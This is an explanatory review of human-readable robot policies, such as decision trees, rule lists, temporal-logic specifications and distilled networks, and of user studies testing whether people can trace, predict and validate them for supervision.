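# Human-readable robot policies and people's ability to understand and supervise them

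## What a readable robot policy is and how understanding is tested

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In robots that learn by trial and error through deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that nobody can follow by eye. A human-readable policy states the rule in a form a person can work through on paper, such as a branching series of questions, an ordered list of if-then rules, a logical formula or a plain sentence.

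Some engineers want readable policies because software can check their structure for errors, and it hardly matters to them whether a person ever reads the policy. Others hope that people will use the policies to predict what the robot is about to do, and to notice and correct unsafe rules. Researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that people can do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called policies or plans in temporal logic interpretable, but in none of them had anyone other than the authors tried to interpret the result.

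### The forms, with one example

The state is the list of values the policy uses to choose an action, such as positions, speeds, distances and whether the gripper is full. Anything missing from the state cannot affect the choice, even if it is obvious to a person in the room. In reinforcement learning notation, a policy is a function π from the set of states S to the set of actions A.

A decision tree is a policy in the form of branching tests. Each test compares one value in the state with a threshold, the answer picks the branch, and the branches end in actions, known as leaves. The depth is the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and an action. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the action. (A behaviour tree, despite the name, is something else: a control structure that runs actions and checks in an order fixed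 by branching control nodes.)

A hypothetical robot brings parts to a person at a workbench and leaves them on a delivery shelf. Its state has three values: whether it is carrying a part, how far the nearest person is from the shelf, and how many parts remain on the bench. Here is a tree of depth two for this robot.

```
Is the robot carrying a part?
  yes:  Is a person within 1 metre of the shelf?
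          yes:  WAIT
          no:   DELIVER
  no:   Are fewer than 3 parts left on the bench?
          yes:  FETCH
          no:   PARK
```

Suppose the robot is empty-handed, a person stands half a metre from the shelf, and two parts remain. The answer to the first question is no and the answer to the next is yes, so the robot fetches, regardless of the person's distance. If the robot is instead carrying a part, the person is 0.8 metres from the shelf, and five parts remain, both answers are yes and the robot waits, regardless of the number of parts.

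The same policy as a rule list:

1. If the robot is carrying a part and a person is within 1 metre of the shelf, WAIT.
2. If the robot is carrying a part, DELIVER.
3. If fewer than 3 parts are left, FETCH.
4. Otherwise, PARK.

The order of the rules matters in a way that order in the tree does not. Rule 2 alone would send the robot to the shelf even with somebody's hand in the way, and it is safe only because rule 1 already covers that case. The policy can also be written as a sentence: "When carrying a part, the robot delivers it unless a person is within a metre of the shelf, in which case it waits; when empty-handed, it fetches a part if fewer than three are left and otherwise parks." All three versions choose the same action in every state, but people may not read them equally well.

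Rule 1 joins two tests with an "and", but some researchers use a stricter form. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) defines a rule list as a lopsided tree in which the yes-branch of every test leads directly to an action. With only one test per rule, no ordering reproduces the fetching robot's policy, because no single test determines the action. So a rule list may be simpler than a tree partly because it can express fewer policies.

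A logic specification states conditions that the robot's behaviour must meet over time, but leaves open how to meet them. Signal temporal logic, the language used in Siu and colleagues' experiment, expresses such conditions on numerical signals, with operators for "always" (written G, for globally) and "at some point" (F, for finally). One formula they take from the earlier literature contains the clause G[470,491](z < 1.69), which means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. A specification for the fetching robot might require that it never delivers while a person is within a metre of the shelf, and that it delivers at some point whenever fewer than three parts are left. The first is a safety condition (nothing bad happens), which the robot could meet by never leaving its dock. The second is a liveness condition (something good eventually happens).

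Planning software looks for behaviour that fits the formula, so a writer who misreads the formula can get behaviour they didn't intend. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), on misconceptions about the related linear temporal logic, points out that the tools have no safeguard against this, because they check or generate whatever the formula requires.

### Where readable policies come from

The oldest way to get a readable policy is to write it by hand. A person who knows the job picks the tests and thresholds, as with the fetching robot above, and the robot runs them. Silva and colleagues suggest combining hand-writing with learning, by starting from a tree that encodes an expert's knowledge and letting training adjust it.

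Learning a tree directly by trial and error is awkward, because the usual training method improves a policy through many small adjustments and needs to know how each one changes the outcome. A yes/no test gives it nothing to work with. Shift the threshold from 1 metre to 1.01 and for nearly every state nothing changes at all; for a few, the action flips. A differentiable decision tree gets round this with a soft test at each node:

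μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the state, β contains a weight for each value in the state, φ is the threshold and α is the steepness. μ lies between 0 and 1. The tree gives the yes-branch weight μ and the no-branch weight 1 − μ and mixes them, so every leaf contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues trained such trees with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In a small test case with four states, they had found that the main alternative, Q-learning, could settle on any of five thresholds, only one of which was correct.

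The trained tree still isn't readable, since each test weighs all the values at once and answers "0.65 yes". Hardening turns it into an ordinary tree:

1. At each node, keep the value with the largest weight and drop the rest.
2. Divide the threshold φ by that weight, so that it applies to the raw value.
3. Replace the smooth curve with a yes/no comparison.
4. At each leaf, keep only the highest-scoring action.

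Hardening a soft test can discard information that affects the decision. In an invented example, a soft test for "the person is clear of the shelf" gives weight 0.9 to the person's distance in metres and 0.3 to the speed, in metres per second, at which they are walking away, with a threshold of 0.9 and a steepness of 5. For someone 0.8 metres away and leaving at 1 metre per second, the weighted sum is 1.02 and the test gives about 0.65, so the tree favours "clear". Hardening drops the speed and moves the threshold to 1 metre, so the same person now counts as too close.

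How much this reduces performance depends heavily on the task. Silva and colleagues report average rewards (higher is better) in four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, tracking wildfires with drones, and carrying out a combat exercise in the video game StarCraft II. In the pole-balancing task, the network and both soft policies reached 500.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
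|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree fitted to recorded choices of the best model | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Hardening lowered the tree's average score from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole and from 97.9 to −88 on lunar lander. Silva and colleagues describe the hardened trees in these two tasks as competitive with the best network. That is fair for cart-pole but hard to reconcile with the lunar lander results, where the best network scored 87.7. The averages alone don't show which of the discarded weights caused the drop.

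The wildfire result is more encouraging for readability. The hardened tree comfortably outperformed the network, and anyone who reads it can see that the drones never choose to fly south or east. That suits the simulation, where fire always spreads from the southeast to the northwest, but a firefighter might object to it.

### Distillation, and a tree over concepts

The bottom row of the table comes from a third approach: train a neural network (or any other strong policy) first, then fit a tree that imitates it. This is distillation. The naive version records the expert's choices once and fits a tree to the record, and its scores are poor. Better versions go round a loop, which Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out in general form:

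1. The expert network runs the task, and the software records each state together with the expert's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a small tree, the student, to those pairs.
3. The student runs the task and gets into states of its own, some of them bad.
4. The expert labels each of those states with the action that it would have taken there.
5. The new pairs join the old ones, the algorithm fits a fresh student to the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 3.

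Steps 3 and 4 matter most because a student that errs slightly drifts into situations that a competent expert never visits, and the expert's own runs don't show what to do there. Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 policies and found that the one-pass version did worse than the loop on both classic control problems and simulated robots.

The best-known variant is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built for trees. It draws some states into the training data more often than others, in proportion to

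V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the expert carries on from state s, and Q(s, a) the total if the robot first takes action a and the expert then resumes. The difference is what the worst possible mistake in s would cost. Where it is large the tree has to be right, and elsewhere it may be sloppy and stay small. For perfect play at the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) against 7,967 for the same loop without the weighting.

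Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy that agrees with the expert at every step but one earns nothing, while a policy that disagrees at every step but one earns nearly the full reward. How often a distilled tree agrees with its expert can therefore be a poor measure of how well it performs. A tree that is "99% faithful" may still get the one decision that the task depends on wrong.

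Some policies do not fit into a small tree. Bastani and colleagues' trees range from 3 nodes for cart-pole to 9,757 for a simulated running robot, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that approximates the expert poorly also performs poorly. Results for navigation robots are mixed. In *MSVIPER* (2022), Roth, Liang and colleagues distilled networks into trees and ran their obstacle-avoidance tree on two wheeled robots among moving people. In simulation, that tree, with 411 nodes, matched its network (0.30 reward per step against 0.29). For finding and following a person through a warehouse, a tree of 1,681 nodes scored 0.19, compared with 0.464 for the network.

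All of these trees need a state made of meaningful numbers, but a robot with a camera receives pixels. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts the images into such numbers. A language model proposes yes/no concepts for the task, such as "bread inside microwave" or "fridge door open", and people remove the unsuitable ones. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, labels the training images with those concepts. A small layer on top of a fixed image network then learns to give each concept a value between 0 and 1, and a decision tree tests those values to pick the robot arm's next skill, such as opening the microwave. The vision-language model is not used once the robot is running. Across four kitchen tasks, with trees of depth seven at most, the average number of tests per decision ranged from 3.2 to 5.8.

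In one of their errors, the bread was already in the microwave, but the concept layer gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555. The tree's threshold was 0.578, so the policy chose to open the microwave when it should have closed it. Setting that one value to 1 by hand produced the right choice. The tree made the fault easy to find, but the wording of a test can mislead, since most people would take 0.555 for a weak yes. In another task, the tree's threshold for an open cabinet door was 0.29.

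### The policy itself, or a picture of it

If a robot runs the tree shown on a screen, a person who traces the tree correctly knows what the robot will do. If the robot still runs the original network, or the soft tree before hardening, the person knows only what an approximation would do. Suppose the fetching robot runs its original network, and a poster by the bench shows a tree distilled from that network. A worker traces the tree correctly, concludes that the robot will wait, and reaches for the shelf. The robot may deliver anyway, because the network can choose a different action from the tree.

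Hand-written policies avoid this problem, and so does any learned tree that the engineers actually install. But installing the tree loses some reward, possibly all of it in the lunar lander's case. It can also introduce faults that the network did not have. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree for a simplified Pong scored perfectly in 50 test games, but a theorem-proving program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. It may have failed from others, but the researchers had no way to find out. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and proved that the fixed tree never loses.

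ConceptTree falls between the two cases. Its tree selects the skills, so it is part of the policy rather than only a description of it. But a trained network decides whether the bread is in the microwave, and separate learned controllers move the arm. A person can't tell from the tree how either one works.

### Two senses of being able to follow a policy

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out from a policy what it will do in a given state. Lipton (2016) popularized the term in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which is mainly about models that classify or predict. He suggests that, in the strict sense, a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that a tree's simulatability can be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed to compute a single output. These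 can differ greatly because a single decision uses only one path, and each extra level can double the size of the tree while adding one test to the path.

Wen and colleagues' tree for the coffee-making task contains about 55 tests, of which an average decision uses fewer than six. A person can therefore predict the robot's next action by following about six tests, but may have to check all 55 to learn whether it will ever pour with no cup in place.

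Lipton denies that trees and rule systems are interpretable by nature, a point that people who cite him in favour of trees tend to leave out. He says a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers have mostly responded by keeping their trees small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his notion and caps the depth of ordinary trees to satisfy it. Kohler and colleagues apply both senses to policies and measure running time and file size instead of testing human readers. A depth cap rests on a guess about how deep a tree people can understand, which needs to be tested with people.

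### What experiments ask people to do

There is no agreed procedure for testing whether people understand a robot policy. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes the same gap for simulatability in general, and uses multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Experiments on robot policies use five broad kinds of task, and "people understood the policy" means something different in each.

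- In tracing, the person has the written policy and the values of the state, and works out the action. Silva and colleagues gave participants five cart-pole states for each policy. This tests Lipton's first sense and little else.
- In prediction, the person sees a scene and says what the robot will do next, with or without the policy in view. They have to get the state out of the scene themselves. For the fetching robot that means judging by eye whether somebody is 0.9 or 1.1 metres from the shelf.
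- In validation, the person judges whether a policy or specification always leads to acceptable behaviour. Siu and colleagues showed people a capture-the-flag game with a specification and asked whether every plan that satisfied it would win. One losing plan made it invalid, so the person had to search for an exception.
- In joint work, person and robot share a job, and the experimenter measures how well the pair does or how well the person keeps track of events. The policy is one influence among many here. Reading it also takes time away from the job.
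- In correction, the person changes the policy so that the robot behaves better, which requires finding the responsible test and foreseeing what else the change will affect.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another, as the fetching robot shows. Suppose the bench is empty, the robot is carrying a part, and the worker is standing beside the shelf waiting for it. Anyone who can read the tree will correctly trace this state to WAIT. But the worker is waiting too, so neither will move. The policy meets the safety condition but fails the liveness condition, and a person could trace a hundred states without error before noticing. Someone thinking about injuries might naturally widen the safe distance to 2 metres, which would make the standstill more common.

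Many studies also ask people how clear, usable or interpretable they found the policy, usually on a scale of agreement. These ratings are useful because people who find a display unpleasant may stop looking at it, and then its accuracy doesn't help them. But a rating records a person's opinion of their own understanding, whereas a correct answer has to match the policy. Short words and a tidy layout make a tree feel clear but don't stop a reader from missing a case. Silva and colleagues' study used ratings to test the hypothesis that trees and lists are more interpretable than a network, and completion times to test a second hypothesis about efficiency, but neither measure counts correct traces.

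Lucky guesses can inflate counts of correct answers. Someone who guesses among the fetching robot's four actions will be right a quarter of the time, or half the time if there are only two actions.

Siu and colleagues collected both kinds of data from the same 62 people, who rated their confidence after every answer. Confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the difference was statistically significant but tiny (0.09 standard deviations). A supervisor could therefore have learned almost nothing from the participants' confidence about which answers were right.

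## Tracing a decision tree compared with tracing a neural network

Tracing is the least demanding of the five tasks, so any advantage readable policies have over neural networks should show up here. Overlapping teams at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested for this advantage in three studies, each time using decision trees they had developed themselves.

In the earliest study, which used cart-pole, Silva and colleagues sent 15 people an online questionnaire with three policies: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a small neural network. The tree and the list came from the experiments. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also timed them.

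The type of policy clearly affected the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). F would be around 1 if the three policies were equally liked. In follow-up tests, both the tree (t = 6.02) and the list (t = 4.24) scored higher than the network.

Silva and colleagues analyzed the times with Friedman's test, which ranks each person's three times and checks whether the rankings agree across people (Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001). With 15 people and three policies, Q reaches its maximum of 30 only if everyone's times fall in the same order, so the participants were close to unanimous. They were faster with both readable forms, the tree (z = −4.07) and the list (z = −5.23), than with the network. The published tests do not compare the tree with the list.

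Fifteen people tracing five states under three policies should have produced 225 answers, but neither the paper nor its appendices report how many were correct. Accuracy matters here because cart-pole has only two actions, push left and push right, and someone who ignored the tree and guessed would finish very quickly, which would count in the tree's favour. Silva and colleagues conclude that trees and lists are better aids "in reducing human frustration and increasing efficiency", which is a fair reading of the ratings and times. Those measures don't show that people traced the trees correctly, although with trees this small they probably did.

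### How hard the network was

Silva and colleagues also simplified the trained network before participants traced it, replacing its weights with binary ones to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. They report no reward for the simplified version, so it's unclear whether it can balance a pole. After the questionnaire, they showed participants the full network, and participants consistently said they would have given up if they'd had to use it.

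The simplification seems to strengthen the result, since the tree did better even against a network that was easier to trace than the real one. But the full network was also very small. The best network for cart-pole had no hidden layer, meaning no intermediate step between inputs and outputs. It takes four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is turning), computes one weighted sum for "left" and another for "right", and picks the larger.

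Take some invented weights. Suppose "right" scores 0.2, 0.7, 3.1 and 1.4 per unit of the four values, and "left" scores −0.3, −0.6, −2.8 and −1.5. Subtracting one set from the other turns the whole network into a single test:

push right if 0.5·position + 1.3·speed + 5.9·angle + 2.9·turning rate > 0

For a cart at 0.1 moving at −0.4, with the pole at 0.05 and turning at 0.6, the sum is 0.05 − 0.52 + 0.295 + 1.74 = 1.565, so the policy pushes right. These four multiplications are more work than comparing one number with a threshold, but little reason to abandon a questionnaire. The network's layout may have been part of what put participants off. A fourth condition, with the same network written as one inequality, would have separated the effect of the layout from that of the arithmetic.

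Most networks can't be rewritten like this. The best network for Silva and colleagues' wildfire task had eight layers with a nonlinear step between them, which is too complex to trace by hand. So the cart-pole study probably understates the difference between a small tree and a typical robot's network. It also provides little evidence about small linear formulas, which some people may find readable.

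### Counting correct answers

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, scored participants' answers in a survey. Their decision trees learn to schedule tasks by imitating experts. Because experts differ, the model also keeps a few numbers representing each expert's habits. The survey used a very small version of the problem, in which simulated schedulers chose among three tasks. Each scheduler followed a hidden rule that favoured either the highest- or the lowest-numbered task, and participants worked out which task the model would schedule next.

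Twenty university students took part, according to the main paper. They gave more correct answers with the tree than with a neural network (p < 0.01) and took less time (p < 0.01). On a 13-item questionnaire, they also rated the tree and the process of using it as more interpretable (p < 0.05 for each). The written results give significance levels but no average scores, so they don't show how much better the tree did.

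The comparison was fairer than the one for cart-pole. Paleja and colleagues used the smallest trees and networks that reached near-perfect accuracy, and rounded the numbers in both to the nearest 0.25, which lowered accuracy by about 2%. Participants received the tree and the network in random order.

The models also set up the calculation in three different ways. A standard model takes the whole state and outputs a task. A pointwise model scores one task at a time, so the person repeats the calculation for each task and picks the best. A pairwise model (Paleja and colleagues call it counterfactual) compares two tasks and scores how likely the expert is to prefer the first, and the person adds up the scores. The tree in the main result was pairwise, and the supplement also compares it with standard and pointwise networks.

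| Network compared with the pairwise tree | Rating of the model | Rating of the process | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Pointwise | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.37 | p < 0.05 |
| Pairwise | p < 0.01 | p < 0.05 | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

Every significant difference favoured the tree, but the tree was not significantly faster than the pointwise network. This is probably because of the number of calculations. With three tasks, a person has to run a pointwise model three times and a pairwise one up to six times. Each run through a tree may be quick, but the person has to make more of them. Workers care about the total time, so a readable policy can lose its advantage if they have to consult it many times to reach one decision.

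The statistics in this table should be treated with caution. The supplement reports 35 responses but divides them into groups of 14, 11 and 15, which add up to 40. It also describes randomly assigning each student to one of the three set-ups, but it uses paired tests, which compare two scores from the same person. If each student saw only one set-up, the pairwise tree and the pointwise network had different users, so a paired test is inappropriate. The same problem would affect the comparison with the standard network in the main result. Only the bottom row compares a tree and a network that the same students used. It is also the cleanest comparison because both models require the same kind of reasoning, and it shows the strongest effects on time and correctness.

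Another difficulty is that some of the values the tree can test are numbers representing an expert's habits, which the software obtains from the original soft model, before hardening. A person can easily check whether such a number is above 0.5, but can't tell from the tree whether it is the right number for this expert.

### When a leaf contains a formula

In scheduling and cart-pole, the policy chooses an action from a short list. A driving policy must instead set how hard to accelerate and how far to steer. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses trees with a small formula in each leaf, where an ordinary tree would name an action.

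In Paleja and colleagues' lunar lander tree, for example, one path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the craft is rotating at more than 0 radians per second. The leaf then sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, that gives 0.41 and 0.48. After following the branches, a reader therefore has to calculate the outputs and interpret them, and it isn't obvious to someone who has never flown the lander whether 0.48 is a weak or strong push. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that such outputs may need further processing before end users can understand them.

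The formulas are deliberately short, which lowers the trees' performance. The lunar lander trees averaged a reward of 258 with two state values per formula but only 190 with one, just under the 200 that counts as a successful landing.

A tree like this can contain as many numbers as a network and still be much easier to trace. For a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, the best tree had 49 adjustable numbers and the smallest network had 46. They earned almost the same average reward (911 and 907), although the network made 13 unsafe lane changes in ten test drives and the tree made none. To trace the tree, a person makes two comparisons to reach one of its four leaves, then works out two formulas with two state values each, ignoring the other three leaves. Tracing the network involves almost every weight and all 19 state values every time.

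The user study had 34 participants with an average age of 25. Each of them traced a tree, a network and a paragraph that described the tree in words. For each leaf, the paragraph had a sentence or two listing all the conditions that lead to it, followed by its formula. Participants traced each form three times with different inputs. Each trace produced two outputs, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes, so the maximum score was six per form. Paleja and colleagues don't specify which of their trees and networks the participants saw.

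Participants traced the readable policy more accurately than the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with both the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (both p < 0.001). The pattern was the same for the interstate and a simpler multi-lane ring road. The text reports significance levels but gives the averages only in charts. The accuracy result is the least certain of the three, partly because a score out of six is coarse.

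Paleja and colleagues expected the paragraph to help people who aren't used to tree diagrams, but they found no significant difference between the paragraph and the tree in accuracy, time or ratings. The result could easily be different for a larger policy, because a paragraph of this kind repeats the shared tests for every leaf. A full tree of depth two, with three tests, becomes four passages with eight conditions in total. At depth five, 31 tests become 160 conditions.

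### Practice and context

In the driving study, participants were most accurate and quickest on their first attempt, and the changes over the three attempts did not differ significantly between policy forms. Paleja and colleagues had expected people to improve with practice, and to improve more with the tree than with the network, so two of their six hypotheses were not supported.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that people got tired, or that the first question was easier because it came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars. If the questions followed the order of the drive, as the second explanation implies, the study can't separate the effect of learning from the difficulty of the questions. Shuffling the questions would have fixed that. Three attempts are also very few compared with the practice someone would get from working with a robot every day.

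The study also found no support for the hypothesis that context would help. Some participants saw a picture of the traffic situation along with the numbers. For all three forms, accuracy and ratings were slightly lower with the picture. The picture seemed to slow people down a little with the tree and the paragraph, and to speed them up with the network. The study was poorly suited to detecting an effect because each person saw only one road, either with pictures or without, so an even split would leave eight or nine people in each combination.

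Still, there is good reason to think a picture should make no difference, because a person tracing a policy already has every value the policy uses. Someone who has never seen a car could score six out of six on the driving tree by comparing numbers and multiplying. A passenger or pedestrian, by contrast, has only the scene and isn't told the distance to the next car in metres.

### Guessing a steering move

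Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, ran a small test that comes closer to this situation. A neural network steers a simulated car from camera images. The researchers did not replace it with a tree. They extracted descriptions of its individual neurons, in four steps:

1. Run the network and record the state (speed, distance from the lane's centre, heading error and so on) together with each neuron's activity.
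2. For each neuron, fit a small decision tree that estimates its activity from the state.
3. Train a classifier to go the other way, from the neuron's activity to a path through its tree.
4. Print the conditions along that path, joined by "and", as a logic program.

The third step is there because a robot on the road may not have access to its exact state. Participants saw the camera image and the resulting programs, and guessed which of two steering-wheel angles the network would choose. The wrong angle always had the opposite sign, so participants were choosing between left and right. They could also answer that they didn't know, and tick a box if the program was no help.

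People predicted programs from neural circuit policies with an average accuracy of 0.648, compared with 0.603 for programs from other networks. Neural circuit policies are a sparsely wired type of network that Wang and colleagues had found to be the most interpretable by their own measures. The difference in accuracy is smaller than the spread around either average (0.065 and 0.053, respectively). Satisfaction with the programs differed much more, at 0.971 for neural circuit policies and 0.814 for other networks.

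Random guessing between two options would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so the programs don't seem to have helped much. They may not have helped at all, since a driver who sees the road bend left can guess left without reading the program. Both accuracy figures come from people who could see the programs, so we can't tell how well they would have done from the image alone.

The programs were also often inaccurate. Wang and colleagues found that, in the driving task, the conditions in an inferred path were true of the actual state between 52% and 62% of the time, depending on the type of network. A participant who read "the car is to the right of the lane's centre" might well have read something false. Even a correct program describes only when a neuron is active, so the reader still has to work out how that neuron affects the steering.

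Wang and colleagues call their study minimal and draw few conclusions from it. They note, among other limits of their method, that each program covers a single moment, so it can't express a strategy that unfolds over time, and that people chose the state variables beforehand, which may leave out something the network had learned to use. Low accuracy in this study is therefore weak evidence against readable policies in general. If a tree actually steers the car and its inputs are right, it contains no false conditions.

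### Computing an output and checking a policy

The three tracing studies give good evidence that people can compute a small tree's output by hand faster than a network's, and two of them also found more correct answers with the tree. These results are unsurprising, and they may matter little for supervision, because nobody needs to work out a network's output on paper when a laptop can compute it for any state in a fraction of a second. Tracing by hand is useful to supervisors only if working through a tree teaches them something about the policy that the laptop's output doesn't. That may well be true, but the researchers in these studies never took the policy away afterwards and asked people what the robot would do.

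In both the scheduling paper and the driving paper, Paleja and colleagues conclude that trees are quicker to validate than networks. The word "validate" can mislead, because they measured how long people took to compute outputs for given inputs. Validating a policy would require covering every state, including those not on the questionnaire, and three traces through a four-leaf tree leave at least one leaf unchecked.

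The driving paper includes two trees that could be used to test whether people who can trace a policy can also judge how safely it drives. Both were interstate trees with four leaves, and neither caused a collision or a hard brake in ten test drives. The tree with two state values per formula made no unsafe lane changes. The tree with one value per formula made 30, by pulling into gaps that were too small or trying to move into lanes that didn't exist. Paleja and colleagues found this difference by running the simulator. They could have shown participants both trees and asked which car they would rather be in, since a person could trace both perfectly without knowing which one drives more safely.

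## Predicting a self-driving car from a tree, a text or a program

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), 231 participants watched clips of a simulated car on a highway and predicted what it would do next, once from the clips alone and once with the car's policy as well. This task puts people closer to a passenger's position than tracing does. Everyone saw the same policy, but its format varied from person to person.

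### One policy in four formats

The highway has three lanes of traffic, all moving in the same direction. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier preprint of the study, gives the state as sixteen numbers, which are the positions and velocities of the four nearest cars. For that preprint, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote 200 policies for the car by filling in a blank tree from a fixed menu of tests and actions. Tambwekar and Gombolay picked one with seven tests and eight leaves, a complete tree of depth three, which was the largest size in the collection.

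Participants saw this policy as a tree diagram, a paragraph of basic text, a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation, or pseudo-code, which is a set of if-else statements laid out like a computer program. The fetching robot's policy would look like this in pseudo-code:

```
if carrying_part:
    if person_distance < 1:
        wait
    else:
        deliver
else:
    if parts_left < 3:
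        fetch
    else:
        park
```

Each format states the whole policy that the car follows, so a wrong prediction can't come from a mismatch between the description and the car's behavior, as it could with a tree that only approximates a neural network.

The two papers give different sources for the basic text. According to the preprint, it came from workers, who each described their tree in their own words when the policies were collected. Tambwekar and Gombolay say they generated it from the tree with a simple template. The difference matters for applying the result to other robots, because a template always produces the same stiff style, while people's descriptions vary a lot.

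### Four predictions, made twice

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. It ended with the car reaching a finish line for some participants and crashing for others, although the same policy drove the car in both versions. The video stayed at the top of every page so they could rewatch it.

They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next set of actions from five options, including "none of the above" and choices such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", and rated their confidence in the answer. Next, they repeated the four tasks with the policy in one of the four formats. The session ended with a questionnaire about usability and trust.

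A person guessing at random would get an average of 0.8 of the four questions right. Seeing the clips a second time might also improve people's answers, and no group saw them again without the policy. The study can therefore show that one format works better than another, but not how much any of them helps.

Tambwekar and Gombolay combined the answers and the confidence ratings into one score:

score = Σ (c_after × d_after) − Σ (c_before × d_before)

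Each sum runs over the four questions, where d is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, which rises in steps of 0.2 from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). "Before" and "after" mean before and after the explanation.

Suppose a participant first gets two questions right and two wrong, all at confidence 0.6. Her "before" sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. When she can see the policy, she gets three right at confidence 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, so her "after" sum is 3 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 2.0. Her score is the difference, 2.0, on a scale from −8 to 8.

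A participant who gets all four questions wrong both times, but whose confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.2, has sums of −3.2 and −0.8 and a score of 2.4. This is higher than the first participant's score. That is partly reasonable, because a supervisor who knows he doesn't understand the car is safer than one who is confidently wrong. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean good predictions, so the number of correct answers is easier to interpret.

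### More correct answers with the tree

Tambwekar and Gombolay used regression to estimate the differences between formats. This statistical model can adjust for other influences, such as how many questions a person got right before seeing the policy. An estimate's standard error measures how much it would vary if they repeated the study with new people.

| Measure | Better format | Worse format | Difference | Standard error | p |
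|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of four | Tree | Simplified text | 1.257 | 0.374 | < 0.001 |
| Correct answers out of four | Tree | Basic text | 1.138 | 0.355 | < 0.01 |
| Correct answers weighted by confidence | Tree | Simplified text | 0.571 | 0.167 | < 0.001 |
| Correct answers weighted by confidence | Tree | Basic text | 0.480 | 0.160 | < 0.01 |
| Score | Tree | Simplified text | 2.517 | 0.558 | < 0.001 |
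| Score | Pseudo-code | Simplified text | 1.414 | 0.555 | < 0.05 |

The advantage is large, at more than one question in four, and appears on all three measures. Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference between the tree and the pseudo-code, so the results don't show that a diagram is better than every written form.

Simplifying the text does not seem to have made predictions more accurate. Tambwekar and Gombolay included the simplified version partly to test whether a text they expected to be easier would improve people's understanding. The simplified text trailed the tree in accuracy by slightly more than the basic text did.

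By contrast, Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference between a tree and a paragraph in their driving study, though with only 34 participants they could have missed a real one. The task may also have mattered, because their participants were given every value in the state, which makes checking a condition in a sentence about as mechanical as checking it in a diagram. People watching a video clip first have to decide which car to look at. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants wrote that the tree helped them focus on the car that mattered most to the decision, and according to the preprint they correctly picked the closest car. But this is only one comment, and a participant with the simplified text also praised it for showing how the car would interact with its surroundings.

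### Which formats people rated highly

The questionnaire had 16 statements about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted it from research on electronic services by replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent". One statement about usefulness was "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance".

People rated the simplified text as more useful than the pseudo-code (estimate 47.6, standard error 12.5, p < 0.001) and the tree (29.1, standard error 12.5, p < 0.05). Tambwekar and Gombolay calculated these estimates after applying a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the ratings to a power so that they suit the statistical model better. The estimates are therefore not in questionnaire points and show little about how much more useful people found the text.

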